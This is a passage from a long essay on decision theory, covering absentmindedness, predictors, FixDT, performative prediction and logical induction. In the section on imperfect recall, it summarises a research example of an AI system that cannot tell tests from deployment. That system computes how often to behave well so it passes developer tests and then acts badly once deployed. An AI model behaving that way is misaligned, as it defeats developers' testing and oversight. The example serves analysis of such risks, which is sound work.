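The same holds in every problem where only exact copies of the agent depend on the policy. If the agent makes some action very slightly more likely at every visit, the chance that this changes its behaviour at more than one visit is negligible. The total effect is therefore the sum of the effects of changing one visit at a time, each weighted by how often that visit occurs. Generalised thirding uses the same weights, so a policy is an equilibrium exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise its ex ante value to first order. An ex ante optimal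 policy always meets this condition, as Piccione and Rubinstein proved, because no other policy has a higher ex ante value.

The converse is false, because the slope can also be zero at policies that are not optimal. Dorothea, whose twin Theodora faces the choice twice, has three equilibria: cooperating with probability 0.88, which is her best policy; cooperating with probability 0.36, which is her worst; and always defecting. The coin game in which both answers must match has the trap of always asking for $10. It also has a worse equilibrium, asking for $20 with probability 1/3 on each side of the coin, which is worth $6.67 on average.

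An agent with the right self-locating beliefs is therefore permitted, but not required, to follow the best policy. If it is sure that it follows a worse equilibrium, its beliefs and causal reasoning give it no reason to switch. Someone who defends CDT by appealing to simulations still needs to explain why the agent should expect to be at the best equilibrium.

The agreement between the two standpoints is still useful to economists. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) models a person who considers a series of offers without knowing how many came before. The equilibria are the same whether judged at the moment of choice or ex ante, so the modeller does not have to specify what this person believes about the date.

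### Predictors that run no simulations

Many predictors don't copy the agent exactly. Cooper and colleagues ask whether causal reasoning can still support the ex ante optimal policy if the agent forms suitable beliefs about where it is. With an imperfect Newcomb predictor, the answer is easy. The predictor that is right 75% of the time could be simulating the agent after tails and filling the box at random after heads. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, so one-boxing comes out ahead by

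⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 = $332,667.

A halfer gives it probability 1/4 and also takes one box.

Theodora is harder to model because her probability of cooperating is a cubic function of Dorothea's, but Cooper and colleagues find a set of simulations that reproduces it exactly. At each awakening, Theodora simulates Dorothea three times. With probability 5/6 she then does what most of the simulations did, and otherwise she does the opposite. Dorothea could be any of the six simulations or the original, so she assigns a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation. Her best policy is then an equilibrium.

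They prove that this method works exactly when the dependence function can be written as a polynomial in the action probabilities with no negative coefficients. It fails, for example, if your twin cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that you cooperate. This twin never cooperates if you never do, and always cooperates if you cooperate half the time. But if you cooperate half the time, there is some chance that every sample the twin takes of your behaviour will be a defection, however many it takes. The twin must then defect, because it would see the same samples if you never cooperated. So it can't be certain to cooperate, and no number of simulations can reproduce its behaviour.

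If the dependence function is merely continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. The predictor samples the agent's action many times and responds to the observed frequency as if it were the true probability. The best policies of each approximate problem are equilibria of that problem, and they approach the best policies of the original as the number of samples grows. However, many inferior policies can also be limits of equilibria if the sequence of approximations is strange enough.

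The most general method, which Cooper and colleagues call generalised generalised thirding, does without simulations. It needs only a differentiable dependence function. We can see how it works by letting the monster in the Surprise Game be prepared with some probability F(p) other than p. Let F′(p) be the rate at which this probability changes with p. The agent picks a positive weight ρ and acts as if it had a probability of ρ/(1 + ρ) of being the monster. If it is the monster, it supposes that switching from "safe" to "fight" raises the probability of being prepared by F′(p)/ρ. The advantage of fighting is then

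[0.5 − F(p) − ρ × (F′(p)/ρ) × p] / (1 + ρ).

Inside the brackets, ρ cancels and leaves the slope of the ex ante value. A larger weight makes the agent more confident that it is the monster but less confident that its action makes a difference if it is. Every weight large enough to keep the monster's probabilities between 0 and 1 therefore leads to the same equilibria, which always include the ex ante optimal policy.

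This neat result helps a defender of CDT less than it may appear to. If the predictor really simulates the agent, the agent has an independent reason to think it might be in the simulation, but otherwise the only justification for the weights is that they reproduce the slope. Cooper and colleagues point out that the agent may even have to give some probability to being a twin whose shoes are a different colour from the ones it can see. The method also works for any evidential correlation, whatever its source, so on the evidential reading of the smoking lesion, the agent would have to treat itself as possibly being the lesion. A causal decision theorist who thinks that people with the lesion should smoke is unlikely to accept beliefs that reverse this advice.

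The approach stops working in the poisoned wine problem. The best policy is never to drink, but an agent that is sure it never drinks also knows that the wine is safe. Drinking would gain it 1 if it is the agent, and its choice doesn't matter if it is the predictor, because nobody is going to drink the wine. So it wants to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that every theory of self-locating belief leads to this result if it meets two modest conditions. The agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that exists, with its choice there affecting what the copy does, and it must give no probability to situations that never occur.

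How much this matters depends on whether such predictors are possible. Bell and colleagues observe that it may not be feasible to read exact probabilities from an agent's source code, but that it is always feasible to estimate them from samples. Such an estimate responds continuously to changes in the agent's probabilities. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent 1,000 times and poisons the wine if any simulation drinks. The best policy is then to drink with a probability of about 1 in 200,000, and this is an equilibrium. Sampling doesn't remove another limit of the methods, which is that they assume copies following the same random policy make their random choices independently. Cooper and colleagues show that their results can fail when those choices aren't independent.

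### What learning agents settle on

So far the agent has known how the world responds to its policy, but Bell and colleagues study agents that learn from rewards. In their example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so careful driving looks better, with fewer accidents and little lost time. But if the company makes all its cars careful, other drivers will find out and start cutting them off. The daily trials couldn't reveal this problem because they varied the car's actions but not the policy that other drivers knew about.

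Value-based learners keep an estimate of how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable policy, meaning one under which no other action would be better. Otherwise the agent would eventually notice the better action and change course. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can therefore settle only on two-boxing, which is worth 5, even though one-boxing is worth 10. In the Surprise Game, it could settle only on fighting half the time.

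An agent that stops exploring can avoid this result. If it is one-boxing when it stops, it may keep one-boxing forever, since it never finds out that two-boxing would pay slightly more.

A common type of agent takes the action that currently looks best, except for a small chance of trying another. This agent never settles on a policy in Death in Damascus, where the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. If it explores 1% of the time, Death can predict its city with 99% confidence, so the agent survives only about 2% of the time instead of half.

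Agents that choose more smoothly between actions do better. In simulations of a variant where being caught in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, they reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions where learning pushes such agents away from the only ratifiable policy, and prove that their policies almost surely never converge. Policies also seem not to converge in rock-paper-scissors when the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning and the opponent chooses moves with the same probabilities as the agent. Simulated learners kept cycling between the three moves, but the paper does not prove that they always would.

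These 2021 theorems apply only to agents that assign values to actions, which excludes the infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues because it assigns values to whole policies. That agent chose the best policy in Newcomb's problem, in Death in Damascus (including the unequal version), and in the coordination game, where a value-based learner could get stuck on B. It had nothing to learn, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could learn how the world responds to its policy and then choose well.

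### How hard it is to find the best policy

Knowing that the best policy is an equilibrium narrows the search, but the best policy can still be very hard to find. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which an agent forgets things it once knew, including problems with absentmindedness. Choosing a policy in such a problem is equivalent to maximising a polynomial whose variables are the action probabilities. The driver's polynomial, 4p − 3p², has one variable and degree two, but the polynomials for larger problems can have thousands of variables and many peaks.

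Finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. Finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard in general. With utilities suitably scaled, it is NP-hard to tell whether some policy reaches a target value or every policy falls short of it by a fixed margin. Finding an approximate equilibrium is much easier, since the agent can start with any policy and keep improving it, but this also becomes hard if the approximation has to be extremely precise.

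Many researchers avoid part of the difficulty by excluding absentmindedness. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), for instance, assumes that players always know how many moves came before. Without absentmindedness, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

Tewolde and colleagues keep absentmindedness in, partly because it arises when developers test AI systems in simulation. In one of their examples, a system prefers an action that its developers consider bad. The action is worth 10 to the system after deployment, while behaving well is worth 1. Before deployment, the developers run a test with probability 4/5, and if the system passes, they run another with probability 4/5. A system that behaves badly in a test gets 0. It can't distinguish tests from deployment, so its policy is a single probability c of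 behaving well, with value

V(c) = (10 − 9c)(0.2 + 0.16c + 0.64c²).

The system's best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43 to it. Always behaving badly is also an equilibrium, but is worth only 2. A system that is sure it always behaves badly has little reason to pass a test, because another test will probably follow and it will fail that one. A search that moves uphill ends at this worse equilibrium only if it starts with c below about 0.02; otherwise it finds the best policy.

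Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems to see how often simple methods succeed. The largest has 23 million points in its decision tree. Some problems are elaborate versions of the example above. Others involve finding suitable people, such as blood donors, while forgetting everyone unsuitable to protect their privacy, which is like playing Battleship and forgetting every miss. The rest are random. Gurobi, a commercial program, searches for the best policy and can prove that it has found it. The other methods look only for an equilibrium. Gradient descent changes the policy in the direction that improves it fastest, and AMSGrad is a version that adapts the size of its steps. Regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current policy, and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. RM+ is a version that resets negative totals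 to zero.

| Method | Problems finished within the limits (of 61) | Problems where no other method found a higher value (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 | 22 |
| Gradient descent | 44 | 27 |
| AMSGrad | 60 | 37 |
| Regret matching | 51 | 43 |
| RM+ | 55 | 43 |

Gurobi could finish only the smaller problems. On a testing problem with about 3,000 points, it needed 61 seconds to find a policy that RM+ found in 0.28 seconds. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching is the best approach for large problems. It found the highest value more often than gradient descent or AMSGrad, and it has no settings to tune. AMSGrad finished more problems, but its results use the best of 27 combinations of settings for each problem.

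On the testing problems that Gurobi finished, the equilibria that the other methods found were also the best policies. On one random problem with about 12,000 points, however, Gurobi took more than an hour to prove that the best policy has a value of 1.00, and none of the other methods found a policy with a value above 0.97. Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems on which every equilibrium-seeking method, from almost any starting point, ends at a policy with close to the worst possible value.

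## Choosing among beliefs that make themselves true

Sometimes an outcome depends on what an agent believes, as well as on what it would do. In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case in which Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If he gives himself a probability p of making it, his chance of making it is exactly p. Any belief Bob holds about his chance will therefore be accurate, so evidence can't tell him which one to hold, though some are clearly better for him than others.

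Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, is a proposal for cases like this. Abram Demski wrote it up in *FixDT* and gives Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat most of the credit for the ideas. Instead of a prior, the agent starts with a map b. The input is any set of probabilities the agent might adopt, and the output is the set of probabilities that events would have if it adopted them. When beliefs have no effect on the world, b gives the same output for every input, and that output is an ordinary prior. The agent then chooses its probabilities p under two constraints:

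- Epistemic constraint: p must be a fixed point, so b(p) = p.
- Instrumental constraint: among the fixed points, p must have the highest expected utility.

For Bob, b(p) = p for every p, so every belief meets the first constraint. The second constraint leaves only p = 1, so Bob becomes certain that he will make it and then succeeds.

The epistemic constraint can lead to worse outcomes. Suppose Bob's chance of success is 0.1 + 0.8p instead. The only fixed point is 0.5, so under FixDT he believes 0.5 and falls half the time. If he were certain of success, he would fall only one time in ten, but his certainty would be inaccurate. Demski keeps the constraint because once an agent inflates its probabilities, it is unclear whether they are still probabilities, or why anyone should calculate with them. This is a good reason for an agent that will use the same numbers in many other decisions, but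 it is less persuasive for someone who is about to risk falling into a chasm.

### When an accurate belief exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954 by showing that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast will come true even when published.

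For a single probability, a continuous function b must have a fixed point, a value of p where b(p) = p. b(0) can't be less than 0 and b(1) can't be more than 1, so b(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. Since b(p) − p is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to many probabilities at once. It holds for any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself, and the probability distributions over a finite number of outcomes form such a set.

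If b is not continuous, there may be no accurate belief. An example is the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 1/2." If the agent's probability p is below 1/2, the sentence is true, so b(p) = 1. If p is 1/2 or more, the sentence is false, so b(p) = 0. Therefore no p satisfies b(p) = p.

FixDT therefore requires the agent's map to be continuous even where the truth jumps. For example, the map could fall in a straight line from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51, which gives it a fixed point at 0.5. An agent that assigns the sentence probability 0.5 is still mistaken, because 0.5 is not below 1/2 and the sentence is therefore false. Demski treats continuity as a limit on self-knowledge, in that the agent can't read its own probability precisely enough to distinguish 0.5 from a number just below it.

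Alternatively, one can keep the jump and fill in the gap, so that the map returns every value from 0 to 1 at p = 1/2. Kakutani's theorem, which guaranteed ratifiable policies in the previous section, then guarantees a fixed point, again at 1/2. Demski likens this to a theory that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two co-authors drafted in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes their result as a way around many classical paradoxes of self-reference. (Logical induction, which the next section explains, has to handle a similar sentence, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes.)

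### A motor that responds to belief

Suppose an engineer connects a robot's motor to the robot's own expectations. If the robot gives probability p to the motor running, the motor runs with probability

b(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

This is an S-shaped curve with fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1. To see how they differ, suppose the robot starts slightly away from 1/2 and repeatedly replaces its belief with the frequency that the belief produced.

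| Step | Starting from 0.4 | Starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The fixed points at 0 and 1 attract nearby beliefs, and the one at 1/2 repels them. Each step multiplies a small distance from a fixed point by roughly the slope of the curve there, so the distance shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1 and grows if the slope is steeper. The slope is 6p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and 1.5 at p = 1/2.

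A FixDT agent instead compares all the fixed points and adopts the best. If running the motor would be useful, the robot believes that the motor will run, and so it runs. If running it would do damage, the robot believes that it will stay off. The robot never selects an action separately, because selecting the belief is enough. Demski suggests that all action could work this way, with fingers typing what their owner expects them to type and troops going where their general expects them to go. An action would then be just a part of the world that responds to the agent's probabilities, and the theory would no longer need a list of available actions.

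### What the agent can't learn at a fixed point

The robot can do this only if it knows how the motor responds. Demski would like the robot to learn this for itself, but gives reasons, though not a proof, for doubting that it can.

An agent that doesn't know b can give weights to several hypotheses about it and pick a fixed point of their weighted average. After each observation, it shifts weight to the hypotheses that were pulling its probability towards what happened. For example, if it believed 1/2, one hypothesis was pulling that probability down towards 1/3, and the event did not happen, that hypothesis gains weight.

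Now suppose that the S-shaped curve is the truth, that the robot wants the motor to run, and that its only other hypothesis is b(p) = p/2. If the true hypothesis has weight w, the mixture is

w(3p² − 2p³) + (1 − w)p/2.

When w is below 0.8, the only fixed point of this mixture is 0. The robot therefore believes that the motor will stay off, and it stays off. Both hypotheses predicted this, so their weights never change, however long the robot watches. The false hypothesis needs just over a fifth of the weight to remove the good fixed point, and it then keeps that weight indefinitely.

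A few trials at p = 1 would show that the hypothesis is false, since it predicts that the motor would then run only half the time. But the robot would have to adopt a belief it considers inaccurate to run those trials, and the epistemic constraint forbids this. Every learner misses out on things it never tries, but most learners, unlike this robot, are allowed to try them.

The prospects are better near an attracting point. If w is 0.9, the mixture has a fixed point at 0.936. A robot that adopts this as its belief will find the motor running 98.8% of the time, which favours the true hypothesis, so its belief will move closer to 1. Near a repelling point at 1/2, a robot that believes 0.52 will find the motor running 53% of the time, which counts against any hypothesis that was pulling its belief back to 1/2.

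So attracting fixed points look learnable and repelling ones do not, but an attracting point isn't necessarily a good one. If the engineer had made the motor run with probability ½ + ½(2p − 1)³, the fixed points would still be 0, 1/2 and 1, but 1/2 would attract and the other two would repel. Starting from 0.9, the robot's belief would go to 0.76, 0.57 and 0.50, so the robot could learn to leave the motor to chance but not to switch it on.

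Demski's other example is a news network that forecasts bank runs. The network publishes only figures that it expects to be accurate, and if several would be accurate, it chooses the one with the fewest runs, so it is following FixDT. But bank runs are an attracting fixed point and their absence is a repelling one, and each week brings about 5% more runs than the network forecast. If it forecasts 100, there are 105, and if it then corrects its forecast to 105, there are 110.

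### Attempts at repair

One idea is to build an actuator that shifts the agent's probability towards the better outcome, instead of copying it, and then acts on the result. If running is better and the agent believes it will run with probability p, the actuator might run with probability 0.9p + 0.1. The only fixed point is then p = 1, and it is attracting. But the actuator now needs information about which outcome is better. Demski points out that one might as well let it make the whole decision from the agent's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory again.

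The network could instead bias its reports. Suppose it expects as many runs as last week but publishes a figure 10% lower. The number of runs is then multiplied each week by 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so it falls. This works only while viewers believe the figures. Once they notice the cut and correct for it, the number again grows by 5% a week. The published figures are also no longer the network's real probabilities, which was Demski's objection to inflated beliefs.

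Active inference, a theory of the brain, suggests treating a goal as a belief that the agent holds at an artificially high probability. *agents as webs of beliefs*, a 2026 forum post that builds on FixDT, gives the example of a runner who has a 0.36 chance of winning a race if she trains and a 0.04 chance if she doesn't. She thinks there is a 0.25 chance that she will train, so her chance of winning is 0.12. If she now fixes her belief in winning at 0.28, she must raise her probability of training to 0.75 to be consistent. Her belief about training is self-fulfilling, so she becomes more likely to train. But if she wants to win, she should train for certain, and she arrived at 0.75 only because she happened to choose 0.28. If she had fixed her belief in winning above 0.36, even being certain that she would train would not have made it consistent, and she would have had to believe something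 false about the race.

The post proposes replacing the fixed belief with a drive, which is a slight upward push on the belief. Evidence keeps the figures 0.36 and 0.04 from moving, but nothing constrains the probability of training, so even a tiny push can eventually move it to 1. The agent also no longer has to find and compare every fixed point, a requirement the post describes as one of FixDT's main faults.

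This works for the runner because every belief about training makes itself true. It works less well for the S-shaped motor. If the robot believes that the motor will stay off, and a drive adds 0.05 to the output of its map, its belief rises only to about 0.06 and stops. Getting the robot away from the bad fixed point would take a drive of nearly 0.1, which would distort its other beliefs. The post acknowledges the general problem that such an agent may get stuck in a local equilibrium.

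Decision markets might help with false hypotheses that are never put to the test. In a market that guides decisions, a trader can bet heavily that some option would turn out badly. If the bet dissuades the decision maker from taking that option, the trader gets the money back without having been proved right or wrong. The hypothesis p/2 kept the robot away from its good fixed point in the same way. The standard remedy is to choose at random now and then, giving every option some chance, so that every bet carries a risk. For a FixDT agent, this would again mean adopting beliefs that it considers inaccurate. Demski thinks that a decision market design by Caspar Oesterheld may be the best remedy, but has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT.

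Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of *FixDT*, doubts that the theory needs repairing and sees nothing wrong with choosing only among attracting fixed points. Kosoy sketches how an agent could then learn what it controls. The agent watches two switches, one that follows its beliefs and one that behaves like a fair coin. It doesn't know which is which, so it gives the two possibilities equal weight. If the first switch keeps landing where the agent expected and the second looks random, the weight shifts to the hypothesis that it controls the first. The agent's belief about that switch ends up close to 0 or 1, and it can choose which. If the switch instead responded in the way that makes 1/2 attracting, the mixture would have only one fixed point, so the agent would have no choice to make.

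This is a good answer for an agent's own limbs, because whoever builds the agent can wire them so that the useful beliefs are attractors. It doesn't help the news network, because nobody designed how the depositors respond. The sketch also leaves out hypotheses like p/2, under which the agent has no control.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Statisticians and computer scientists study the news network's problem under the name performative prediction, which Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues introduced in 2020. Write D(θ) for the data that result from publishing a forecast θ. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, a forecast can be good in two senses:

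stable: no θ′ has a lower error than θ on D(θ)

optimal: no θ′ has a lower error on D(θ′) than θ has on D(θ)

Stability corresponds to FixDT's epistemic constraint. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, because the data a stable forecast produces never count against it, even if another forecast would do better. Optimality differs from the instrumental constraint, because an optimal forecaster minimizes its error, which may not be good for anyone else.

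Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, have a bank-run example that makes the difference clear. If a newspaper announces that a bank will suffer a run with probability p, the real probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A FixDT forecaster who wants the bank to survive announces 0.1. Suppose the newspaper pays its forecaster by a proper scoring rule, which makes honesty the best strategy when forecasts have no influence. Under the quadratic rule, a common choice, the forecaster receives twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus p² + (1 − p)².

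| Announced probability | Real probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The forecaster scores highest by announcing that a run is certain, even though this announcement is inaccurate and does the bank more damage than any other. Quadratic scores are higher when the outcome is easier to predict, and this forecaster can make it easier to predict.

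Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For each rule, some responses have a single fixed point, but the forecaster would rather announce something else. Under fairly mild assumptions about how responses vary, the highest-scoring announcement is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps at the extremes. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random responses, the average straight-line distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. When there are only two outcomes and the response is not too steep, a special rule can make this error as small as one likes, but the stakes then vary enormously between probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

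A forecaster can reach a fixed point by repeatedly treating the world's latest response as given and choosing the most accurate forecast for it. The fixed point it reaches depends on its starting forecast. In the newspaper example, starting at 0.5 leads to 0.1, and starting at 0.65 leads to 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI system built only to make predictions could be safer if trained this way, because it would not choose its fixed point for any purpose of its own. In FixDT, by contrast, the agent chooses among fixed points to pursue its goals.

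Repeating the process doesn't always work. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a condition that guarantees it will. For a single probability scored by squared error, the condition amounts to the slope of the response staying between −1 and 1 everywhere. But then there is only one fixed point, so the instrumental constraint makes no difference. Without such a limit, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), finding a stable forecast can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows a fast method. Even so, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that stable forecasts are easier to find and check than optimal ones.

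Random forecasts remove much of this difficulty. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, consider an outcome that is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher, much like the self-referential sentence. A forecaster that predicts the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it predicts the average of all past outcomes instead, its forecasts approach 1/2. They also prove a more general result for learning methods with "no regret", whose average error ends up no worse than that of the best single forecast in hindsight. If a forecaster runs any such method for long enough and then picks at random from the forecasts it made, the mixture is almost stable, however abruptly the outcome changes with the forecast.

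This settles whether a stable forecast exists, but a stable forecast can still be a bad one. A robot that always expects its motor to stay off is never wrong, so it has no regret. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a more extreme example. An event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Switching at random between 0.5 and a number just above it gives forecasts that are right on average and pass every test that varies continuously with the forecast. But their squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible when the event responds to forecasts in this way. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of 0.01.

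In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) tries to remove the incentive to steer decisions by using at least two forecasters, who predict what would happen under each available action. Suppose the probability of a good outcome is 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under another, and a single forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster is honest and the decision maker takes the better action, its expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better action has only a 0.2 chance of a good outcome, the decision maker takes the other action, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56.

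Hudson rewards each forecaster with its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that raises everyone's score equally. The decision maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast for it. If one of two forecasters understates how good the better action is and the other is honest, the decision maker still takes the better action, and the dishonest forecaster expects to lose 0.22. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and the forecasters predict its outcome honestly.

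This would also deal with the trader who bets against an option so that no one tries it, since a better-informed rival could profit by correcting the bet. However, the proof assumes that every forecaster already knows what each action would lead to, and the robot had no way to find that out.

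## Choosing a policy before the thinking is finished

An agent can calculate ex ante values only if it has a prior and enough time to work out what each policy leads to. Real agents have to choose before finishing this work, and doing more of it changes their probabilities much as an observation does. For example, someone should give the trillionth digit of pi an even chance of being odd only until they calculate it. Uncertainty that more computation would settle is called logical uncertainty.

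If an updateless agent's own conclusions count as evidence, it should presumably value policies by the probabilities it had before reaching those conclusions. But it also needs to reason to find out which policy is best, and it couldn't compare policies at all if it ignored all its conclusions. It must therefore use some of them and ignore others. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it gives every provable claim a probability of 1 from the start, so there is no earlier state of ignorance to return to.

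### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and four colleagues, 2016) gives a theory of such probabilities based on an imagined market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n, written Pₙ, is the reasoner's probability after n days of thought. The market is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trading strategy that risks only a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits from it. For example, if the price of "this digit is odd" stayed well above 0.5 for digits that nobody could yet calculate, a trader could profit by selling those shares.

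The construction relies on the fact that for any trader, there are prices at which that trader would make no trades. The algorithm combines traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the resulting probabilities predict theorems before they are proved, and the reasoner comes to strongly trust its own reasoning. These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the earliest prices can be almost anything.

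### Demski's procedure

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses an inductor twice, once to choose a policy and once to carry it out:

1. Run the inductor until day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent that will think for a million days stops after about 20.
2. Take a list of candidate programs, each of which turns a full set of market prices into an action. Use the prices on day f(n) to estimate the expected utility of adopting each program.
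3. Adopt the program with the highest estimate.
4. Run the inductor on to day n, give the program the prices it has reached, and take the action that the program returns.

In symbols, with p for a program, the agent's action is p\*(Pₙ), where

p\* = argmax_p E_f(n)(u | policy = p).

The later prices take the place of an observation. The program can use anything the agent has worked out by day n, but the early prices determine how the program uses that information. One candidate program is "take whichever action looks best by the day-n prices", so the agent can still choose to behave like an ordinary updater.

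Occasionally the agent explores by adopting a random program, at times the market can't predict on day f(n). The list of candidates also grows with n, but slowly. If it grew too fast, many estimates would be poor, and the top program would tend to be one the agent had overrated. When the list grows slowly, traders can profit by betting against all the leading candidates whenever the top program is overrated, which corrects the prices.

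### Where early ignorance helps

An agent that reasons about its own behaviour can fail even a simple choice between $5 and $10. Suppose it is sure that it will take the $5. In logic, a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true, so the agent may also accept "if I take the $10, I will be worse off". It then takes the $5, as expected, and never finds out that it was wrong. In Demski's procedure, the agent sometimes takes the $10 while exploring, which gives the market evidence of what that choice is worth. Early ignorance also helps. On day f(n) the agent can't yet rule out adopting any of the programs, so it can sensibly ask what would follow if it adopted each one.

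Now suppose that in counterfactual mugging Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid. Let q be the price of "the digit is odd" on day f(n). A program that pays when asked is then worth

(1 − q) × $10,000 − q × $100,

which is above zero as long as q is below about 0.99. The agent therefore adopts that program, and pays on day n even if by then it has calculated the digit and knows that it is odd. Early ignorance keeps the even case in the calculation. Demski concludes that the agent learns to pay whenever the digit is too hard for the market to calculate by day f(n).

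In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent faces Newcomb's problem but can run the inductor to day n, while the predictor can run it only to some earlier day g(n). An agent that waits until day n to decide can simulate the predictor, so it knows what is in the opaque box and takes both boxes, just as updaters do when the boxes are transparent. The predictor can still learn that agents of this kind take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An EDT agent too slow to run the simulation would have taken one box and received the million.

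Demski's procedure solves this if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). In that case, the agent adopts a program before it knows the forecast, and the predictor has time to repeat the agent's early calculation and respond to the result. On day f(n), adopting a one-boxing program is good evidence that the box will be full, so the agent adopts one and follows it even after simulating the predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can gain about $50 more by one-boxing slightly more than 95% of the time than by always one-boxing.

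Another of Demski's cases shows that it may be impossible to make an agent choose its policy before it knows too much. Someone builds an agent to plant flowers, and runs it only if they can tell from its code that it will plant them. Planting is costly to the agent, but never existing would be worse. The agent plants flowers if it chooses its program before it knows that it exists. But if its axioms or its first sensory data already imply that it exists, no choice of f makes it choose early enough.

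Choosing early also offers a way around FDT's problem of having to suppose something mathematically impossible. By day n, the agent may have proved things that contradict its procedure outputting "both boxes". On the earlier day f(n), that output doesn't contradict anything the agent knows, so the agent can condition on it. The account of what depends on the agent's policy changes with the amount of computation, which fits Demski's view that no single set of counterfactuals is correct.

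### No rule for when to choose

For the procedure to work, day f(n) must come after the prices have become sensible and before the agent learns what it should ignore. If the prices are nearly arbitrary until day 50 and Omega's digit takes 1,000 days to calculate, any day between the two will work. But if the digit takes only 30 days, no day is suitable. A slower-growing f will eventually handle more problems, but the agent will need a larger n before it chooses well in any of them. Demski offers no principle for choosing f and calls the procedure a "dirty trick".

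Richard Ngo, commenting on Demski's post, suggests adding a stage in which the prices on day f(f(n)) determine how to use those on day f(n). Martín Soto replies that each extra stage protects the agent from knowing too much too soon, but gives more control to a stage with very little information. Soto thinks no general solution exists, because choosing too early or too late just means having updated on too little or too much. A designer would have to know in advance which facts the agent should ignore. Stuart Armstrong asks whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and commit at once, but Demski answers that its first beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise one.

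Demski would prefer to rely on human intuitions about which facts to ignore, since mistakes in either direction could be serious. An agent that ignores too much may let its behaviour depend on beings we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little may miss out on valuable cooperation.

The agent also can't reconsider its policy after choosing it, although the program it adopts can use later beliefs and might even imitate a better program.

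### Troll Bridge

The procedure fails in one problem no matter how slowly f grows. An agent can stay on its side of a river, which is worth 5, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10. If the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, but the troll leaves the bridge alone if the agent crosses because crossing looks best. The agent should therefore cross, but Demski presents an argument, due mainly to Sam Eisenstat, that it will end up refusing to.

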